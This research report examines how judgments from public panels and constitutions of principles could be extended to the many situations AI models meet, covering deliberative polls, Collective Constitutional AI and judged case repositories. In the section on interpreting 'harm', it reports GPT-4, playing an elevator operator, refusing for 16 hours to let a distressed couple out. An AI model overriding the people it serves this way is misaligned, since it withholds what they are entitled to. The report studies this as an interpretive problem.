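# From a few deliberated questions to the full range of AI model behavior

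## The questions a panel settles and the situations a model meets

More than a billion people use AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, write text and carry out tasks. For the most part, the companies that build these models decide how they should behave when a request is risky or when the user's wishes conflict with another person's interests. Several of these companies write their decisions into a constitution or model specification, a document of principles and rules that they train a model to follow. Since about 2023, companies and research groups have also put some of these questions to members of the public, through online surveys or in organized discussions that last a weekend.

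A group can carefully discuss a few dozen questions at most. A widely used model receives more requests than that every second, and no group has discussed most of the situations behind them. Public judgment can guide a model only if it can be extended from the questions people discussed to those they didn't. How hard that is depends on the size of the gap, and estimates of that size vary by orders of magnitude with the counting method.

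In this report, a panel is any group of people who judge questions about AI behavior. A situation is everything about a request or task that could affect how the model should act, and a case is a situation written down for people to judge. A ruling is a panel's recorded judgment on one case, with any reasons the panel gave. Past rulings cover a new situation if they settle the answer or at least allow someone to predict it reliably. The coverage gap is the set of situations that past rulings don't cover.

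### Minipublics and what deliberation adds

A minipublic is a small cross-section of the public whose members learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a judgment. Organizers usually choose the members by lot. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė compared such processes across countries for the OECD and found that 59% used a two-stage lottery. In this method, organizers send invitations at random, then hold a second draw among the people who accept, so that the final group matches the population on traits such as gender, age, location and income. Members hear from experts, question them and talk in small groups. The average process took 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks and ended in a joint recommendation, which authorities were usually free to reject.

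The forums most relevant to this report follow a different design, the Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised in 1988. A representative sample first answers a questionnaire. Its members then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, typically over a weekend, before answering the same questionnaire again. They don't have to reach agreement, so the organizers average their individual ratings rather than report a joint verdict.

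The argument for deliberation is that an ordinary survey records opinions people have had little reason to think through. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a 2011 deliberative poll in South Korea in which support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear dispute rose from 43% to 78%.

Shifts of that size are not typical of the forums on AI, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the discussion caused them. Meta ran its first forum on generative AI with the Stanford lab in October 2023, and the organizers also twice surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, subtracted the change in the control group from the change among participants. Of the 36 items compared in each country, the remaining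 shift was statistically significant on eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two per country. One of the four American shifts concerned a proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations even without telling them. Its average rating fell by nearly a point among participants, but it also fell by more than a third as much in the control group.

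So deliberation left most average answers about where they were, but it may do more to increase the number of people who have an answer. In November 2025 Meta and the lab held a forum on AI wearables, mainly glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. Among the 319 American participants, the share with no opinion on whether the glasses should decide for themselves when to record fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, and opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). These figures only compare answers before and after the forum, and some of the change may come from answering the same questionnaire twice. Discussion also produces reasons and exceptions that a rating on a scale does not contain, and these matter a great deal when someone tries to apply the answer to a new situation.

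### Three routes from a panel to a model

Suppose a user writes that a board meeting starts in half an hour and asks for one punchy paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut the company's IT costs by 50%. This request comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), which collects requests where a model cannot honor two legitimate values at once. The model could write the paragraph as asked, write it and add a warning, or refuse to promise the saving. A panel can influence that choice in several ways.

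A panel can write principles. It might agree, for example, that a model should not help people mislead others about money. The developer then adds that principle to its constitution and trains the model on the document. Anthropic did something like this in 2023 in Collective Constitutional AI, with principles from about a thousand Americans. The panel doesn't see the particular situations the model will meet, such as a board meeting, so whoever or whatever interprets the principle during training, often another AI model, decides whether it applies.

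Alternatively, the panel can rule on the board-meeting request itself, or one close to it. It might decide, for example, that the model should write the paragraph but call the saving an estimate. A model or a human reviewer then looks up the stored ruling when a similar request arrives. This gives a definite answer for the request the panel judged, but leaves open how similar another request must be for the ruling to apply. OpenAI's study of public input on its model specification and the "moral graph" project, which collects people's values, also started from concrete prompts, though both then derived something more general from the answers.

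A ruling can also become training data. The developer gathers many judged examples and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the replies people preferred. No one looks up the rulings afterwards. Each ruling's influence is somewhere in the model's billions of parameters, and no one can identify the ruling that decided a given reply.

Most exercises so far have used none of these. Meta takes its forums' findings to its product and policy teams. It says one result was mute assist, a feature that followed a forum on bullying in virtual worlds. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on AI, wrote after nine months of such work that most participatory processes, including its own, were advisory and created little accountability. When a panel's output is advisory, the staff who receive it use their own judgment to apply it to the situations a model meets,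 and they usually leave no record of how.

### What the exercises covered

The Collective Intelligence Project calls its processes alignment assemblies. The list in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* gives each one a single core question. With OpenAI it asked which risks of language models the American public wanted to measure and mitigate, and with Anthropic which principles of behavior the public wanted AI to follow. The two assemblies differ from the Meta forums in a way that is easy to miss. Participants worked mainly through online tools such as Polis and AllOurIdeas, in which people submit short statements and react to those of others, so the results are closer to a very open survey than to a minipublic's deliberation. (More than 300 of the thousand people in the OpenAI process did volunteer for follow-up conversations.)

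The sample sizes for the Meta forums come from Meta's own list, and the number of proposals comes from Stanford. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's CDDRL, which houses Fishkin's lab, gives the number of proposals for the 2024 forum.

| Exercise | People | What they answered | Did they deliberate together? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | 38 proposals | Yes | Chang and colleagues |
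| Meta forum on AI agents, October 2024 | 887 in five countries | 19 proposals | Yes | Meta; Stanford CDDRL |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | 2 guiding questions | Yes | Meta |
| Meta forum on wearables, November 2025 | 550 in the US and India | 2 guiding questions | Yes | Meta |
| Alignment assembly with OpenAI, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | 1 core question | Mostly individual input online | Collective Intelligence Project |
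| Alignment assembly with Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | 1 core question | Mostly individual input online | Collective Intelligence Project |

The units in the third column differ. A guiding question is a heading under which participants rate several proposals, and the 38 proposals of 2023 belonged to twelve broader questions, such as whether a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. The numbers are small in any of these units, and adding participants does not raise them. Meta's forum on bullying in virtual worlds had more than 6,300 deliberators from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the public thinks about the same agenda. Deliberations outside AI cover issues at a similar or slower pace. *Is Deliberation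 an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, describes more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend on five issues.

Organizers choose broad questions on purpose. Meta's criteria require a topic to affect a whole category of governance, not a single product, which is sensible if a panel can cover only a few dozen items. But a broad answer leaves more to interpret. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that its processes found only a few divisive statements for every few hundred that people agreed on, and part of that agreement probably comes from how general the statements were.

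### The breadth of use

In late September 2026, OpenAI said 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). Two months earlier, it had reported one billion active users across all its products, along with more than two million businesses (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, 2026).

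The number of users gives only a minimum for the number of requests. Each weekly ChatGPT user sends at least one message a week, so 1.2 billion weekly users send at least 1.2 billion messages a week, or about 2,000 a second. The true number must be far higher, partly because OpenAI lifted the limit on text messages for free accounts in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

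The volume of messages is a problem because the messages vary, and the best evidence of their variety comes from Anthropic's own traffic. *Values in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 3,307 distinct values that Claude models expressed in real conversations, from the familiar to entries as specific as "diplomatic cooperation". Zhang and colleagues point out that the typical constitution is much less fine-grained, and they used the catalogue to generate conflicts between values. Any two values can conflict in some request, and 3,307 values make 5,466,471 pairs. They drew 150,000 pairs at random, under 3% of the total, and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values, including the board-meeting paragraph. They then put the requests to twelve leading models. In a set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 drew substantially different behavior from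 most of the models.

The researchers designed the requests to be hard, so they don't show how often such conflicts come up in ordinary use. The number of pairs also falls sharply if neighboring values can share an answer. Huang and colleagues arranged the catalogue in a hierarchy, one level of which has only 26 categories, or 325 pairs. Whether the relevant number is nearer 325 or five million depends on how far a judgment about one value carries over to its neighbors, which can't be determined from a catalogue.

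An agent is a model that acts for its user, for instance by browsing, buying or writing to people, and checks its own results as it goes. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project expects hundreds of governance questions to follow once systems act on people's behalf. A single request to an agent involves many decisions. Somebody who asks an agent to arrange a family trip has not said whether it may enter a passport number on an unfamiliar site, accept a non-refundable fare, or tell the hotel about a child's allergy.

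The 2025 Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies, dealt with this kind of system. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but grew more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. This guidance is useful, but the agent must still decide at each step whether, for example, a $40 deposit counts as a high-risk financial action, because an agent that asked about every step would be of little use.

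Long tasks also require higher coverage than single replies. Suppose past rulings settle 98% of the decisions an agent faces, and a task contains 50 decisions. If the unsettled ones fall independently, the agent has only a 36% chance of completing the task without meeting one (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). At 95% coverage, the chance is 8%. These figures are too low because decisions within a task are not independent (an unusual task tends to contain several unusual decisions), but an agent is still more likely to meet an unsettled decision in a long task than in a single reply.

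### What a panel's hours buy

A panel of 100 people who each give 40 hours has 4,000 person-hours in total. Forty hours, or five eight-hour days, is generous. The OECD recommends at least four full days in person for a high-quality process, which is a little above the average that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found.

If each question takes five hours of learning and discussion, a panel of 100 people working together can settle eight questions in 40 hours. The organizers could instead split the panel into ten groups of ten and give each group its own eight questions, for a total of 80, but the results would be less precise. If the public is evenly divided on a question, the 95% margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and about 31 for ten.

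With a margin of error of 31 points, a group of ten's verdict on any contested question is close to a matter of luck. When the public is evenly split, a random group of ten will divide seven to three or more lopsidedly, either way, about 34% of the time. Fewer than one in ten thousand panels of 100 people would show a majority of 70 or more. A developer who took the verdicts of such small groups at face value would build chance results into its model. Small groups do much better on questions where nearly everybody agrees, so splitting the panel makes sense for those questions, provided someone can identify them in advance.

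At five hours per person per question, 4,000 person-hours allow 800 individual judgments. Organizers can assign 100 people to each of eight questions, ten to each of 80, or one to each of 800, which leaves no deliberation. The error on each question grows with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions make it a little over three times as large.

The formula also makes the small groups' results look more precise than they are. It assumes that members answer independently, which is not true of people who have just spent five hours persuading each other. It also assumes a truly random sample. For the 2023 Meta forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels, and only 1,545 of them, about 9%, took part. Weighting by age, gender and education corrects for some of the differences between those who took part and those who didn't,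 but not for differences in how much the subject interested them.

The Meta forums moved faster than five hours a question. They covered 38 proposals in one weekend, which leaves about 25 minutes for each even if both days ran to eight hours. At that speed, the imaginary panel would cover about 95 proposals in its 40 hours with all 100 people present. The Meta participants also sat in groups of eight to ten, but every group in a country discussed the same agenda, so the lab could pool their ratings and avoid the error of a single small group. Twenty-five minutes seems too short to weigh the exceptions to a proposal, though, since that time must also cover the briefing and the experts.

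### Counting situations, and why the count overstates the gap

The possible situations far outnumber the eight or 80 questions a panel settles. If 20 yes-or-no features can affect how a model should answer, they define 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different situations. For the board-meeting paragraph, these features might include whether the 50% figure has a source, whether the audience will rely on it, and whether the user is an employee or a student doing a business-school exercise. At 80 questions per sitting, panels would need more than 13,000 sittings to cover every situation, and a twenty-first feature would double that number.

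The wearables forum is a mild example of this with real questions. The organizers asked who should decide how people may use AI glasses, and varied one feature, the setting. After deliberation, 67.9% of the American participants supported letting people decide for themselves in public, 49.4% at work or school, and 83.5% in private. Support for having no rules was 24.3%, 17.4% and 45.4%, respectively. Using three settings tripled the number of questions and changed some of the answers. In discussion, participants raised other features that the proposals had left out. Most opposed glasses that record without being told to, but many favored them in an emergency or when a disabled wearer needs the device to interpret the surroundings.

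Even so, a panel would not need to rule on each of the million combinations, because most features make no difference to most questions. If only three of the 20 features mattered, they would combine in eight ways, each covering 131,072 situations, and the panel could settle the entire million with eight rulings. But it is hard to know which three matter. A panel that had ruled on AI glasses without thinking about blind users would have given an answer that looked complete but was wrong for them.

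Counting also treats every situation as equally common, but some surely come up much more often than others. Suppose there are a million types of situation and each occurs with a frequency proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the second most common type comes up half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. The *k* most common types then account for a share of use equal to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*, divided by the same sum continued to 1/1,000,000. For *k* = 1,000, the two sums are 7.49 and 14.39, so the 1,000 most common types account for 52% of use.

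| Commonest types settled | Share of use |
|---|---|
| 8 | 19% |
| 80 | 34.5% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |

On these assumptions, a single panel of 100 that chose its eight questions well would settle almost a fifth of all use. Reaching half would take 125 such panels, or 13 if each panel split into groups of ten and accepted the larger error. That would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. Beyond half, each further 16 percentage points would take ten times as many rulings, which would soon exceed any budget.

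The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The most common thousand types would make up about 3% of use if frequency were inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, and more than 99.9% if it were inversely proportional to the square. With the original curve but a billion types, they would make up 35%. The calculation also assumes that a panel can recognize the most common types and that one ruling settles everything within a type, although the second assumption is the one in doubt.

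Frequency is a poor guide to importance. At a minimum of 1.2 billion ChatGPT messages a week, the rarest of the million types would still come up about 83 times a week. Requests for help with résumé layout arrive constantly, and a slightly wrong answer does the user little harm. Messages hinting that a relative is in danger may belong to a much rarer type, and a wrong answer there could lead to a death. If types were weighted by the harm a mistake would do, the 52% might stay about the same or shrink to very little, and nobody can tell which from the frequencies alone.

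## Stating general principles and letting the model apply them

The most common answer to the coverage gap is to have a panel agree on general principles and let the model apply them. A panel that wants a model to be honest can say so in one sentence that applies to every request, including the rare and dangerous ones that a list of rulings would cover last. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 in Collective Constitutional AI. Its authors believe the result was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

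### From public votes to a trained model

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements in a version of Polis, without talking to each other. The organizers started the list with 21 statements, and participants had to cast about 30 votes before they could add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

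Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and proposals that training could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. The organizers sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with the support of 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72. One with 100% and 40% support would score 0.40 even if the first group was far larger, so a large group could not simply outvote a small one. The organizers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing constitution had that many, and a document of similar length seemed less likely to disrupt training.

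This score favors statements that hardly anyone objects to, and people have less to object to in a general statement than in one that settles a hard trade-off.

The organizers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This wording suits Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a risky request, a copy of the model criticizes the answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains the model on the revisions. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to a request, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and training makes answers like that one more likely. An AI model therefore decides what "respectful" means for each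 request.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, with the same data, settings and random seeds. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The two models came out nearly level on ability:

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
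| Helpfulness rating (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely significant and means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of direct comparisons. But the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Only the public constitution has a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. This is the study's closest link between something the public asked for and a change in behavior.

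The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but a few chosen prompts can't show how often the models differ. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Their experiment shows that a model can be trained on the public's principles without becoming less capable, but they didn't test whether it does what those thousand people would have wanted in a particular situation.

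### What an assembly should decide

It makes sense for an assembly to state principles and leave their application to others. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because this work needs time and judgment more than specialized knowledge. Xiyue leaves the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, since it depends mainly on specialized knowledge and sharing the details with an assembly might be dangerous. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted legitimately.

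Some organizers already take this approach. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Baobao Zhang, describes a plan for an American public assembly. Expert witnesses would write memos and answer questions, and the members would recommend what kind of framework for AI risk the government should adopt.

General principles can also help in situations that nobody foresaw. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models to judges, cites two handicaps that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw in any attempt to regulate the future. Lawmakers don't know what facts will arise, and they don't fully know what they would want if they did. A panel in 2023 could hardly have ruled on whether an agent should enter a passport number on an unfamiliar travel site, but it could have said that models should protect people's privacy, which would still be of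 some use.

Xiyue's division is convincing for technical incidents, but most of the coverage gap consists of questions about values, which come up each time someone applies a principle. For example, no engineer can find out whether the model should write the paragraph the user wants, promising the board a 50% saving, because the answer depends on how much honesty toward the board matters compared with the user's instructions. Xiyue's own example of a successful assembly, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, turned a general emissions target into concrete policy proposals, which suggests that citizens can do much more than supply the general aim. Xiyue's final task, the review, would at least let citizens see how others had applied their values, and Collective Constitutional AI had no such step.

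### Vehicles in the park

A principle can be worded to cover every situation and still decide few of them. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the classic example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where the words allow more than one answer and a judge has to choose. He later called this feature of rules their "open texture".

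Better reasoning doesn't remove the need for judgment in applying a principle. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on AI for legal work, proposes software that checks the structure of an argument, such as whether it addresses all the required factors in the correct order. The judgment about each factor remains discretionary.

Hart also insisted that a few doubtful cases don't make a whole rule doubtful. Most things people bring to a park are clearly vehicles or clearly not. The principles in an AI constitution probably leave more cases in doubt, because they rely on words like "fair" and "respectful" rather than words for kinds of objects, like "vehicle". *Metis AI* (2026), which applies Hart's idea to AI, draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts, such as justice and fairness. Two people can know every relevant fact and still disagree over whether a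 decision was fair.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller disputed even the core cases. He imagined people who want to install a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but on Fuller's view nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller offered the truck as a counterexample to the claim that a rule's language could ever decide a case by itself.

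An AI model can have the same difficulty with a word as simple as "harm". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. After 16 hours, when one of them was crying, it still refused to let them out, and it released them only later. This was one conversation with an old model, but the law's wording supports either choice because infection and imprisonment are both harms.

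### When principles conflict or have no bearing

Adding more principles doesn't necessarily help, because they can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A model might aim to be accurate, to refer the user to an expert, and to avoid causing anxiety. All three aims are reasonable, and the best answer depends on their order of priority. The paper uses "alignment discretion" for the freedom this leaves to the person or AI model judging which answer is better.

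To measure it, they took the 21 statements that the organizers of Collective Constitutional AI had used to start the voting. They applied these statements to two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had chosen the better or safer of two answers. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged which answer fitted each statement better, or whether the statement favored neither. The pairs fall into three kinds: consensus, where at least one statement favors an answer and none favors the other; conflict, where statements favor different answers; and indifference, where no statement favors either.

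The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The remaining pairs include both those that the principles settled and those to which they didn't apply, and only the settled pairs count as coverage. Adding principles tends to leave fewer cases where none applies but creates new conflicts, while making principles narrower tends to reduce conflicts but leaves more cases where none applies.

Even a consensus didn't reliably match what people chose. In Anthropic's dataset, 28.9% of the time the human annotators preferred the answer that the consensus opposed. In the Peking dataset, the figure was 14.4% for annotators' general preferences. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators weren't working from these 21 statements, Anthropic largely let its annotators use their own intuitions, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. Still, the figures show that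 a list of sensible principles, as an AI model applies them, is an imperfect guide to the judgments people make.

The researchers then used the conflicts to work out how each judge ranked the principles, and calculated the share of principle pairs that two judges ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated rankings about 50%. On Anthropic's dataset, GPT-4o reversed 35% of the pairs in the human ranking (about 74 of the 210 pairs among 21 principles), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed 37%, and DeepSeek-V3 reversed 53%. On the Peking dataset, the same models reversed 25%, 22% and 16%. These models are from 2024 and newer ones may come closer to the human ranking, but a constitution that only lists its principles gives them no ranking to follow.

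Collective Constitutional AI did not rank its principles either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Their training method makes this hard to see because the AI judge considers one random principle at a time, so any balance the model reaches comes from many separate judgments. A panel could try to rank the principles itself, but 95 ideas form 4,465 pairs, and the right order for a medical question may be wrong for a political one.

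### Five models reading the same rule

Interpreters can disagree even when no rules conflict. He et al. reworded Anthropic's 2023 constitution as 56 rules, each beginning "Your response must", and assembled a panel of five openly available AI models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Each model read a user's request and the chatbot's response, then answered yes or no to whether the response complied with a rule, considering one rule at a time.

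The researchers measured disagreement among the five models as entropy. If *p* is the share that answer yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

In a first round with 1,000 of the scenarios, 20 of the 56 rules divided the panel in more than half the scenarios. The worst rule required responses to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and at least one model dissented on it 94% of the time. One of the best rules, about respecting freedom of thought and religion, still divided the panel in 21% of scenarios.

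Some of this disagreement probably arose because the models had to answer yes or no and couldn't say that a rule was irrelevant. A chatbot's help with a spreadsheet formula neither clearly recognizes nor violates a right to equality, so a model could defend either answer. Buyl and colleagues would have counted many such cases as indifference. The 94% also doesn't measure how often training goes wrong, because training under Constitutional AI compares two responses and doesn't ask whether a single one complies. It does show that some rules leave a lot undecided when a model must apply them to everything.

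### Fixing the method or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both with models in law. The first leaves the rule alone and tells every interpreter how to read it. They adapted twelve methods from *Reading Law*, a guide to legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One keeps strictly to the ordinary meaning of the words, for instance, while another looks to the rule's purpose. They tested these methods on all 5,000 scenarios, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement:

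| What the response must do | Entropy with no method | Lowest entropy with a method | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or reconcile the rule's parts |
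| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Reconcile the rule's parts |

Choosing the best method for each rule after seeing the results lowered entropy by a quarter to a third. The best single method for all five rules was giving every word some effect, which lowered average entropy by 23%, from 0.67 to 0.52. Some methods didn't help. Following the purpose, for example, left disagreement over human control at 0.66, slightly above where it started. Methods can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve methods added more disagreement per scenario where the panel had been unanimous than they removed where it had been divided.

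The second remedy changes the wording. A small model proposed new versions of a rule, and the researchers selected for versions that produced less disagreement. In one variant they simply prompted the model for revisions, round after round, and kept the best. In the other they trained it with a reward that gave 80% of the weight to agreement and 20% to staying close to the original text. They used five other rules here, and the most successful rewrites cut entropy dramatically:

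| Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
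| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are falls of 72% to 95%, against 23% to 33% for the first remedy, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. For the rewriting experiment, the researchers replaced the panel of five models with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each scenario twelve times, once with each method of reading, so the starting values are lower. The rewrites made one model's twelve readings agree, but they may do less for five models that learned from different data.

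### Agreement and what the panel meant

Entropy measures only whether the interpreters agree, so it would be zero if they all said yes to everything or no to everything. A rule can therefore score well by becoming trivial, and some of the rewrites seem to have moved in that direction. A recipe for lentil soup arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it complies with the new one because it doesn't promote torture. For recipes this is an improvement. But if a school essay described the slave trade in a neutral tone, the original wording would require the model to express opposition, and the new wording wouldn't. Someone who had voted for the original might feel that the rewrite had dropped the point of the rule.

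He and colleagues asked seven people whether the rewrites substantially changed the rules' meaning. A majority said no for every rewrite by the version trained on all five rules with a reward for staying close to the original. Its rewrite of the torture rule had the lowest average score, 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompting alone did much worse, and a majority accepted only one of its five rewrites. It replaced the rule about long-term risks to humanity with one that almost any two readers could apply the same way but that had a different meaning, requiring each response to include an original "song or rhyme" to promote positive behavior.

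The researchers say their method doesn't guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. Fixing a method of reading has the same limitation. Five models that all read "vehicle" by its dictionary meaning would agree to exclude Fuller's truck, giving an entropy of zero, even if everyone who had voted for the rule wanted the memorial. Agreement is still worth having, since users with the same problem should get similar treatment, and five interpreters who read a rule in five ways can't be carrying out anyone's intention consistently. But models that learned from much the same text may also share a misreading, and then they will repeat it across millions of conversations, whereas a judge who misreads a statute decides one case at a time, and a higher court can step in.

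It can also be hard to find out what the panel meant. Courts can look up the debates that led to a statute but, as He and colleagues point out, the makers of AI constitutions leave no comparable record. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI mostly left votes. Two people who both voted for a respectful AI may have had different things in mind, perhaps politeness for one and frankness for the other. And if Hart was right that people's aims are partly unsettled until the facts arise, the panel may never have had an intention about a situation that none of them had imagined, and would have to decide it for the first time.

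A direct test would ask the people who agreed on the principles how the model should handle a sample of concrete requests, then compare their answers with what it does. Neither Huang and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran such a test. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to implement it, and they suggest having participants judge a model's behavior in particular cases. Caputo also wants decided cases to work alongside the principles, as they do in law.

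## Building a collection of judged cases

A panel that rules on concrete requests leaves less for an AI model to interpret than one that votes for a word like "respectful". People can also agree on a case even when they disagree about the principle behind it. Two lawyers might both want a model to tell a tenant what the law says about deposits, one because tenants have a right to know and the other because the answer can't do much harm. Caputo expects such rulings to make a model more predictable because they show what people meant by "fair" in a range of examples, although the model still needs its own understanding of fairness to make sense of them.

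A case repository is a stored collection of cases with judgments on which responses are acceptable. The difficulty is getting enough cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to generate many cases from a few real questions. They tried their four-step process on legal advice, with funding from OpenAI.

### From one question to a family of cases

The researchers began with 33 seed cases, questions someone might ask a chatbot. Many came from r/legaladvice, a forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what its legal strategy should be. The games are free, and the company makes money from in-game purchases, advertising and selling user data, which it discloses in its terms of service.

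In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers. The experts considered several types of response a chatbot might give to a seed case and discussed which facts affected their choice. For the game company, they named five facts: where it operates, whether its ad providers also collect data, whether minors play the games, what kind of data it collects, and how it words its terms of service. Feng and colleagues call these facts dimensions because each can vary from case to case.

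In the third step, a language model writes new cases. The researchers gave GPT-4 a seed, one dimension and the number of variants they wanted. For the game company and its ad providers, they asked for three:

- The ad providers take no part in collecting data.
- The ad providers collect data independently and don't share it with the company.
- The ad providers collect data and share it with the company.

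But GPT-4 changed more than the one fact. The owner asks about legal strategy in general in the seed case, but about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent in all three variants. If people preferred a general answer to the seed and a detailed answer to a variant, the reason might be the narrower question rather than the ad providers. None of the variants has the company passing data to the ad providers, which also leaves a gap within the dimension they vary.

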